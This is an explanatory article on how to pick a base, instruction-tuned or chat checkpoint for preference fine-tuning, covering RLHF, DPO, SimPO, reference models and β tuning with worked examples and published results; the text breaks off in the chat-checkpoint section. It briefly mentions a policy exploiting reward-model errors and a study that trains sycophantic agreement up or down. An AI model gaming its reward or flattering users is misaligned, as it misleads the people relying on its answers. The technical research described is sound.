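# Choosing a language model checkpoint as the starting point for preference fine-tuning

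## What a checkpoint is and what preference training does to it

A checkpoint is the saved state of a neural network at one point in its training. Its files hold the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who loads them can run the model or continue training it. Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model. Developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust the weights to make answers of the better kind more likely. They have to choose an existing checkpoint to start from, rather than starting with an untrained network.

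Cost explains much of this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI took about 47 days to produce a base model with 32 billion weights on a cluster of 1,024 high-end graphics processors, and about nine more days to complete all the later stages. A team without such a cluster can still afford some version of those later stages if it starts from weights that someone else has published.

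### The stages and the checkpoints they leave

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the phrase "The study found that", for example, a model might put 8% on "participants", 6% on "women" and ever smaller shares on thousands of other tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, over trillions of tokens of text, so that the token that actually came next gets more probability.

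The Olmo 3 family is a good example because its developers released the weights from every stage of training. They pretrained the smaller model, which has 7 billion weights, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web crawls and academic documents. In mid-training, they used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. They then used another 50 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents. The resulting checkpoint, Olmo-3-1025-7B, is the pretrained checkpoint, or base model.

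*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and defines it as a phase between pretraining and post-training, shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, that uses specialised data with general text still mixed in. The specialised data often includes text in the form of instructions. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in the Olmo 3 mix to prepare the model for later training. A "base model" may therefore already have been trained on instructions.

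Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with good answers. Olmo 3 Instruct used about 2.15 million prompts at this stage, which produced an instruction-tuned checkpoint, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT. Preference training on about 260,000 prompts turns that into Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO. A last round of reinforcement learning, with rewards from automatic checks, produces Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the chat checkpoint that most users download. Although the names don't show it, the developers started the Instruct model's SFT from the SFT checkpoint of a sister model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, rather than from the base model. On an intermediate version, starting there raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8.

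Scores that Ettinger and colleagues give for the three later checkpoints show how unevenly the stages act:

| Test (higher is better) | After SFT | After preference training | Final chat checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of chat answers) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

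Preference training doubled the chat score. The final stage added nearly eight points in mathematics, but the other three scores slipped, and factual recall ended lower than it was after SFT. Anyone who starts further training from the finished chat model inherits those trade-offs.

Other developers order the stages differently. Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then preference training and then a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). The Olmo 3 base model is the starting point for three lines, and one of them, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning without SFT. Different organisations can also carry out different stages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) includes the chain of checkpoints for Zephyr 7B, which begins with a base model from the company Mistral and continues with an SFT checkpoint and a chat checkpoint from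 a team at Hugging Face, the main public host of model weights.

### One prompt, two checkpoints

Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a base model continues the text. It may write "Paris", but it may just as plausibly write "What is the capital of Germany?", because questions like this often appear in lists on quiz pages. An instruction-tuned checkpoint of the same model answers that the capital is Paris, and stops. Barolo made a similar comparison with a small Mistral model, Ministral 3 3B. The base version treated the instruction as a passage to complete, while the released Instruct version responded to it as a question. Both versions may hold the same fact, but they differ in how likely they are to produce it as an answer.

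Whether a model stops at the end of its turn depends partly on the chat template, a fixed frame of special tokens that software wraps around a conversation. These tokens mark where the user's turn opens and closes and where the assistant's turn opens. The model writes from there until it produces the closing marker itself. It learns what the markers mean during SFT. They may never have appeared in a base model's training data, or may have appeared only in its mid-training data, so the same template can produce fluent conversation from one checkpoint and rambling from another. Developers also add their own markers. Ettinger and colleagues added special tokens to the Olmo 3 vocabulary for calls to outside tools, and found that a single consistent format was crucial for reliable tool use.

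### What preference training measures

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model being trained the policy. A policy is a rule that gives each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. For a language model, this is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.36. These products shrink fast as answers get longer (200 tokens at 0.8 each come to about $4 \times 10^{-20}$), so practitioners work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of the three-token answer is about −1.02, and that of the 200-token answer is about −44.6.

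The data consist of preference pairs, each with one prompt, two answers and a label that marks one answer as better. In *The Post-Training Frontier*, a Stanford lecture, Sharma explains that developers ask people to compare answers instead of scoring them because comparisons are less noisy. Two readers might give the same summary of a news story 4.1 and 6.6, but they compare two summaries more reliably. The label doesn't have to come from a person, and the answers don't have to come from the model in training. For part of the Olmo 3 Instruct data, the developers took the better answer from Qwen3 32B, a large model from another family, and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, relying on the difference in size instead of judging each pair.

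A reward model turns such pairs into a score. It is usually a language model whose last layer, the one that outputs token probabilities, has given way to a layer that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

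Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Sharma uses two summaries of an earthquake report. The accurate one scores 8.0, and the one that digresses into the local weather scores 1.2. With a gap of 6.8, the formula gives the accurate summary a 99.9% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 would give it 73%. Training lowers the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over the pairs. This loss is close to zero when the model scores the preferred answer far above the rejected one, and large when it scores it far below. The formula uses only the gap, so a reward of 8.0 has no meaning on its own, and adding 100 to every score would change nothing.

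A policy that simply chases this score will find its errors, for instance answers that the reward model rates highly and people do not. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a frozen model, the reference. The charge is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

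The KL divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of how much more log-probability the policy gives an answer than the reference does. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. If the policy gives an answer a log-probability of −40 and the reference gives it −45, the gap is 5, and a multiplier β of 0.02 takes 0.1 off that answer's reward. The divergence can be large if the policy writes answers that the reference almost never writes, but it stays small if the policy only narrows the reference's range. For example, a policy that drops answers making up half of the reference's probability, and keeps the rest in their old proportions, has a divergence of only about 0.69. Maximising the reward minus β times this divergence has an exact solution, which contains the reference model's probabilities as a factor.

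Three training methods recur in the literature. In the first, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. It also clips each update so that a single batch cannot change the policy much.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling new answers during training. It raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model.

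Training on verifiable rewards also uses reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. These checks are harder to fool than a learned score, but Sharma adds that many tasks have no such check.

### InstructGPT and the standard recipe

The usual order of these steps goes back to InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The OpenAI team began with GPT-3 base models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine answers from best to worst, which gave up to 36 preference pairs per prompt.

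To make the initial policy, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the written answers for two epochs (passes through the data), with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The 16 epochs in the paper's main text refer to a separate SFT model used as a baseline. PPO then trained the initial policy against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts. The KL term, with β at 0.02, measured the policy's distance from the checkpoint it started from.

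That hold did not prevent all damage. After PPO the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, among them reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment tax". Their remedy was to go on with a little pretraining during the reinforcement learning, by adding a term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y) - \beta \log \tfrac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining data}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

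The second part rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. The team set γ to 27.8 and used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes. On the smallest model, setting γ to 20 or more recovered the lost scores on the reading tests where the team tried this. Contractors' preference for the model's outputs hardly changed, so the model lost little of what it had gained from preference training.

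Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That result doesn't show that size or pretraining had stopped mattering, because it compares a fine-tuned model with one that was not fine-tuned, on the kind of prompt the fine-tuning was meant for.

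### Three roles for one checkpoint

In this recipe, a starting checkpoint can fill three roles. It can be the initial policy, whose weights change during training; the reference model, a frozen copy against which the KL term measures drift; and the source of the reward model, which is made by replacing the checkpoint's output layer with a scoring layer. Many projects use a single SFT checkpoint for all three, which is convenient but makes it easy to overlook that each role could use a different checkpoint.

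The reward model can start from a different checkpoint than the initial policy and the reference, as it did in InstructGPT. There, the initial policy and the reference were the same checkpoint at each size, while a single reward model with 6 billion weights scored policies of every size. That reward model started from a GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on public language datasets. Ouyang and colleagues say they chose this starting point mostly for historical reasons, and they found similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model. The reward model's size mattered more to them, because reward models with 175 billion weights trained less stably and needed far more compute to run.

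A developer also has more freedom in choosing the reward model than the reference. A reward model only has to score the text of a prompt and an answer, so it can come from another model family and use a different vocabulary. The reference has to assign a probability to each token the policy generates, so in practice it must share the policy's vocabulary, and it usually comes from the same line of checkpoints. DPO has no separate reward model, so the developer chooses only the initial policy and the reference.

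## How the starting model enters the training objective

In RLHF, training maximises the average reward of the policy's answers minus the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that it also prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. PPO's clipping and any constraint on harm are separate from this penalty.

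The starting model enters this objective only as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The initial policy does not appear in it.

### The exact solution

If the policy could take any probabilities at all, the objective would have a solution that fits on one line. For a single prompt $x$, writing out the divergence gives

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[r(x, y) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big]$$

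Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big]$$

Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, the bracket is a single logarithm, with $\pi$ on top and $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$ underneath. The lower part would itself be a policy, except that its values don't add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that:

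$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The term $\log Z(x)$ depends only on the reference, the rewards and β, not on the policy $\pi$. The minimum is therefore at $\pi = \pi^*$, where the divergence is zero.

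Each answer's probability under the best policy is therefore its probability under the reference, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. An answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward. Rewards and β appear in the formula only as the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β that worked with one reward model may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

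### A prompt with three possible answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the reference gives the best of them a probability of 1%.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Fair | 1 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Best | 3 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 20.1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20, which add up to 1.69. Dividing by that sum gives the fourth column, where the best answer has a probability of only 0.12 despite its large multiplier. A policy that always gave the best answer would earn a reward of 3, but its divergence from the reference would be log 100, or about 4.6, for a total of −1.6, compared with 0.52 for the optimum in the table. Halving β squares the multipliers, to 1, 7.4 and 403, and raises the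 best answer's probability to 0.59.

If the best answer instead starts at a probability of one in a million, with the fair answer taking up the difference, it ends at about 13 in a million at β = 1 and about 140 in a million at β = 0.5. Raising it to one half would require a β of about 0.16. At that setting, an answer that the reward model overrates by one point gains a factor of about 500, so lowering β amplifies the reward model's mistakes along with its correct judgements.

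Even this calculation overstates what training can achieve, because it assumes that training can find the optimum. In PPO, the policy learns only from answers it has generated, and it would generate this one about once in a million attempts. Reward scales the probabilities that the reference model already assigns to answers. Two starting models that typically give the same answer to a prompt may therefore differ enormously in how much training can improve them, if one gives the best answer a probability of 1% and the other gives it one in a million.

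### From the solution to the DPO loss

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. Taking logarithms of the solution and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\Big]$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards. Both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt, so they share the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is a comparison of margins. A model's margin on a pair is its log-probability for the preferred answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one. With $\Delta_*$ for the margin under $\pi^*$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for the margin under the reference, the result is

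$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_* - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

This expression has no separate reward in it. Putting the margin of the policy in training, $\Delta_\pi$, in the place of the unknown $\Delta_*$, and minimising the average of $-\log P$ over the data, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_\pi - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big]$$

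Each training step pushes up the policy's margin $\Delta_\pi$ on a pair with weight $\sigma(\beta(\Delta_{\text{ref}} - \Delta_\pi))$, where $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's margin on the same pair. If the policy begins as a copy of the reference, the weight starts at 0.5 for every pair. It shrinks as the policy's margin outgrows the reference's, so a pair with a larger reference margin needs a larger policy margin to reach the same weight.

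The derivation relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which real preferences may not follow. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out the minimum of the DPO loss without that assumption:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \Big(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the frequencies with which an answer appears in the data as preferred and as rejected. The reference is still a factor, but a ratio computed from the data replaces the reward. The loss does not act directly on an answer that never appears in the data, even if the answer is good. The probability of such an answer can still change, because answers share weights in a real network, but nothing in the loss is there to raise it.

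### Preferred answers that the reference finds unlikely

Preference data often come from other models, and the reference may give the preferred answer less probability than the rejected one. This sets too low a threshold for the policy on that pair. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, give an example with β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a policy margin of −1. The policy still gives the rejected answer 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one, but its margin is already 2 above the reference's, so the weight on the pair has dropped to 0.12 and learning on it nearly stops.

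Language models often give the rejected answer in a preference pair more probability than the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues compared these probabilities for three versions of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 preference pairs. Even the version that had already been through preference training favored the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs. Length probably explains part of this, because log-probabilities add up over tokens, which puts a longer preferred answer at a disadvantage.

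The remedy, HyPO, replaces a negative reference margin with zero and leaves the other pairs unchanged. In the example, this raises the weight back to 0.73. The HyPO model won 55.9% of comparisons with a DPO model trained from the same SFT checkpoint with the same settings. HyPO assumes that the labels are right, so when the reference disagrees with a wrong label, the policy learns the mistake more thoroughly.

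Another problem is that the loss depends only on the difference between margins. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers and lowers the rejected one more. Suppose the preferred answer starts at a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one at −50, and training moves them to −62 and −70. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.15, even though the preferred answer is now about seven times less likely. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which may be better or worse.

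Rafailov and colleagues advise using as the reference model the SFT model that generated the answers in the data. When that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers alone and use the result. For their dialogue experiment they had only a base model, Pythia 2.8B, so they fine-tuned it this way before running DPO. The extra step makes the preferred answers reasonably probable before DPO compares them with the rejected ones.

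### Choosing β

Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries, without much tuning, and 0.1 became a common setting. Liu, Liu and Cohan tested how well 0.1 works in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). They ran DPO on UltraFeedback from two SFT checkpoints, Zephyr's Mistral 7B checkpoint and Tulu 2 7B, which is based on Llama 2. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 prompts with GPT-4's own answers, and a correction removes the advantage of long answers.

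| β | Mistral 7B: score | Mistral 7B: pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2 7B: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | output broke down |

For Mistral, lowering β from the usual 0.1 to 0.01 raised the score from 14.03 to 16.25, but lowering it one step further reduced the score by more than that gain. For Tulu 2, the best β was 0.02, and 0.01 left the model worse than before training. The middle column gives the share of held-out pairs in which the policy assigns more probability to the preferred answer. This share keeps rising after answer quality has begun to fall, so it is a poor guide to when to stop.

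Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in individual tokens and found that, at low β, the probabilities of a few tokens change drastically, some by a factor of around 22,000. Among common tokens, the one that marks the end of an answer loses the most probability, which explains why answers get longer as β falls. The KL penalty applies to whole answers and doesn't prevent extreme changes to a few tokens.

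In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) later searched seven values of β between 0.005 and 1 for four starting checkpoints. For the SFT checkpoints they had trained themselves, the best value was 0.005, the lowest they tried. For the released Instruct models, it was 0.05 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.01 for Qwen2.5 7B. The SFT checkpoints probably did best with a lower β because they were weaker and had to change more. A β tuned for one starting checkpoint may not work as well for another, so a developer who compares two checkpoints at a single β may be measuring which one suits that β rather than which is the better starting point.

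### Starting at one model and anchoring to another

The mathematics allows the initial policy and the reference to be different models. If they differ, the exact solution depends only on the reference, so the starting weights would not matter with perfect optimisation. But real training runs are short, so the starting weights determine which answers the policy can sample and how close it gets to that solution.

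The separation also changes training from the first step. In PPO, the penalty starts out positive and pulls the policy towards the reference even where the reward is flat. In DPO, the pairs no longer start with equal weights. For example, if the initial policy has a margin of zero on two pairs, while the reference has a margin of +10 on one and −10 on the other, the pairs start with weights of 0.73 and 0.27 at β = 0.1. The policy therefore learns mostly from the pair on which the reference agrees with the label.

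Liu and colleagues trained a Mistral SFT checkpoint with two stronger models as references. The checkpoint scored 20.25 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, compared with 16.25 when it was its own reference. But Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 itself scores 20.55, so a developer who could have started from that model would have gained nothing by using it as a reference instead. With Llama 3 70B Instruct as the reference, the checkpoint scored only 15.37, even though that model itself scores 34.40.

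Tulu 2 showed the opposite pattern. With the Mistral reference its best score was 7.85, below the 8.50 it had before training, and at a β of 0.1 or less its output broke down. With Llama 3 70B it reached 11.17, slightly better than the 10.46 it got with itself as the reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference has to resemble the policy, for instance by sharing its architecture or pretraining data. The evidence for this is thin: four pairings and a single benchmark, with no measure of resemblance. Llama 3 70B has ten times as many weights as Tulu 2 and splits text into different tokens, so the kinship there is loose. (DPO can do without a shared vocabulary because its loss needs only one total per answer, which each model can compute from its own tokens.)

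A safer second reference is a trained version of the policy itself. In Pre-DPO, Pan and colleagues first train the starting checkpoint with DPO or another preference method, then return to the original checkpoint and train it on the same data, with the trained model as the reference. This raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 2.5 points on average. Extra training doesn't explain the gain. With Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a second pass of ordinary DPO lowered the score from 36.3 to 35.2, while Pre-DPO raised it to 39.3 with the same amount of compute.

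Pre-DPO outperformed ordinary DPO even though Pan and colleagues tuned β for both. In theory, Pre-DPO should have little more effect than lowering β, because the trained reference already contains one factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$ and the second run multiplies in another. The benefit probably arises during a short run, when the new reference gives more weight to pairs that the policy can learn.

Developers can also use several reference models at once. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) builds on a loss that is a weighted average of the DPO terms computed against each reference.

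### Moving the reference during training

A fixed reference can hold the policy back once the policy has become much better than it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the stale reference problem. TR-DPO, the method that *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduced, lets the reference follow the policy in one of two ways. A soft update mixes a little of the policy's weights $\theta$ into the reference's weights after every step:

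$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\, \theta + (1 - \alpha)\, \theta_{\text{ref}}$$

When α is 0.01, the original reference still makes up about 37% of the mixture after 100 steps. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps.

The exact solution shows what this does to the penalty. Suppose training reaches the optimum, the reference moves there, and training starts again with the same reward. The second optimum is the first multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ once more, and after $k$ rounds

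$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{k\, r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original reference. So $k$ rounds at β end where one round at $\beta / k$ would. In the example with three answers, two rounds at β = 1 take the best answer from 0.01 to 0.59. Seven rounds take the one-in-a-million answer to about 0.80, provided that the first rounds can find it. The policy gets there in small steps, which is gentler than one run at a very low β, but no term in the objective now limits its total distance from the original model. Errors in the reward build up in the same way as the reward itself. The original probabilities $\pi_0$ remain a factor however often the reference moves.

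Updating the reference during training has two further drawbacks specific to DPO. Pan and colleagues note that frequent updates keep the two margins close together, so every pair gets nearly the same weight and the reference no longer affects which pairs count more. Lambert explains that with a fixed reference, a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and halve the peak memory. This is impossible if the reference changes.

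Many projects change the reference model without treating this as a method. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trains Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on several preference objectives in turn, using the model from the start of each stage as that stage's reference. This penalty keeps the model close to where the previous stage ended, but does not correct for drift in earlier stages. For evaluation, the study uses the original model as a fixed reference so that measurements are comparable between stages.

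### Training without a reference

Other methods drop the reference altogether. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) adds ordinary imitation of the preferred answer to a term that compares the odds of the two answers. The imitation term takes over the job of keeping the model's language intact. SimPO (simple preference optimization) compares average log-probabilities per token and requires the preferred answer to win by a set amount γ:

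$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and β scales the comparison instead of multiplying a KL penalty. SimPO directly trains the probabilities the model uses when it writes, so a low bar set by a reference cannot end the learning early. It also needs no second model. But according to Pan and colleagues, it is less robust and more likely to cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already had.

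Liu and colleagues removed the reference model from the DPO loss for Mistral 7B without replacing it or changing anything else. At the best β, the model scored 12.84, against 16.25 for DPO, and its answers averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. The choice of β also affected the comparison with ORPO, whose score of 14.7 had looked better than DPO's only because the DPO model used, Zephyr, was trained with a β of 0.1.

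Later comparisons that tuned β are kinder to SimPO. Yuan and colleagues trained from their own SFT checkpoints and from released Instruct models, and scored the results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral 7B, SFT | Mistral 7B, Instruct | Llama 3 8B, SFT | Llama 3 8B, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (fixed reference) | 22.6 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 40.9 |
| TR-DPO (moving reference) | 24.9 | 36.5 | 31.8 | 46.7 |
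| SimPO (no reference) | 27.3 | 38.4 | 30.7 | 46.0 |
| HyPO (corrected reference) | 32.8 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 49.5 |

Much of HyPO's lead comes from using a better reference model, one already trained with SimPO. With the ordinary SFT reference, HyPO's Llama 3 scores drop to 29.3 and 45.3, below both SimPO and TR-DPO, which perform about equally well. In the Pre-DPO experiments, SimPO clearly beat ordinary DPO when training started from SFT checkpoints, but narrowly lost to it when training started from Instruct models. Pan and colleagues suspect that the data caused this difference. They had trained the Instruct models on pairs of each model's own answers, which were closer in length, so SimPO's length correction had less to correct.

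In theory, the optimum of a loss without a reference does not depend on the starting model. Liu and colleagues prove that DPO without a reference is equivalent to maximising the reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The optimum is proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$ alone, as if the reference gave every possible string of tokens the same probability. In the example with three answers, the best one would reach a probability of 0.84 at β = 1, whether it started at 1% or at one in a million.

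In practice, training stops far short of that optimum. Yuan and colleagues, like Pan and colleagues, made a single pass through about 60,000 pairs, with learning rates of around 1e-6. Such a short run adjusts the probabilities that the starting model already assigns, and it partly substitutes for a KL penalty by limiting how far the policy moves from that model. The data also cover only a tiny share of possible answers, so for the rest the policy relies on what the starting checkpoint had learned.

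Starting from the Instruct model instead of the SFT checkpoint raised SimPO's score by 11 points for Mistral and 15 for Llama 3, more than any change of method did from a given starting model. With Llama 3.2 3B, Pan and colleagues got at most 18.1 from their own SFT checkpoint with any method, while the released Instruct model scored 19.0 before they trained it. The Instruct models had already received much more training, and the preference data also differed in the 3B experiments, so these gaps have several causes. Lambert likewise concludes from other studies that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data.

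## Pretrained, instruction-tuned or chat checkpoint

For most model families, a developer can download a base model and a chat model, and make an SFT checkpoint by fine-tuning the base model on example answers. Yuan and colleagues got much better results from released chat models than from SFT checkpoints, but those chat models had already received far more training. Studies on other tasks have found smaller gaps, and in a few cases the checkpoint with less training was the better starting point.

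### The pretrained checkpoint

A base model leaves the most decisions to the developer. It has not been trained to refuse requests or write in a house style, and it usually has no chat template the developer must follow. It also tends to spread probability over a wider range of answers than a chat model does. This can help reinforcement learning, because the policy learns only from answers it generates.

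The drawback of starting from a base model is that the developer's data have to teach it everything a chat model can already do, including stopping at the end of an answer. *PEARL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning, with a solver in the loop, for turning problems in ordinary language into mathematical optimization models. The method worked with a 4-billion-weight chat model, but training was unstable and the results were poor with Qwen3-8B-Base, which has twice as many weights. *PEARL* concludes that a base model first needs SFT to learn the required format.

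*Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) reports a much smaller difference between the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small 24B. All were trained with the same reinforcement learning to work out what a user wants to know and answer accordingly. The base models learned more slowly, but the Instruct versions ended up scoring only about 2% higher on average. The type of output probably explains much of the contrast with PEARL. These models had to write ordinary prose, which a base model can already do, whereas an optimization model has to be in the right format for a solver to use it.

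Most developers do not publish a base model's pretraining corpus, so outsiders cannot tell how many instructions or chat transcripts it contained, or whether it included questions from common benchmarks.

A base model suits a developer who has a thousand or more good example answers and needs their own template, style or refusal policy. It also suits research into what preference training does, because the model has had no earlier preference training to confound the results.

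### The instruction-tuned checkpoint

An SFT checkpoint is the usual starting point for DPO, but few developers publish one, so most teams make their own. The model names in research papers often don't show this step. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), like many similar papers, uses "Llama3-8B-Base" for the base model after SFT with the Zephyr recipe and "Instruct" for the released chat model. A reader who took "Base" literally would conclude that DPO works well straight after pretraining.

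The main thing you may not be able to tell from an SFT checkpoint is where its example answers came from. Another model often wrote them, and SFT copies that model's habits along with its skills. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect such habits to last. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model with SFT alone, with DPO alone and with SFT followed by DPO. Each run aimed to raise or lower one of two behaviours, repeating text or agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour, they found a small set of internal units that track it and the few directions that account for most of the variation in those units' activity. They then measured how much these directions overlapped with the base model's, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

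DPO left the overlap at 0.94 on average, while SFT lowered it to 0.75. Running DPO after SFT lowered the overlap further in all four cases, rather than moving the model back towards the base model. These training runs cover only one model and two behaviours, and the overlap does not measure answer quality. But the results suggest that DPO mostly uses the internal structure already in the model, so a developer should not count on it to undo a poor SFT stage.

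An SFT checkpoint suits a developer who has plenty of preference data and knows, or controls, what went into the SFT.

### The chat checkpoint

A chat model has already had training that few teams could afford to repeat. Earlier preference training can also improve the results of later training. For the Olmo 3 models that write out their reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning from the SFT checkpoint and from the DPO checkpoint. Starting from the DPO checkpoint consistently led to better results. The SFT checkpoint came close on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but did not beat the DPO checkpoint on any test.

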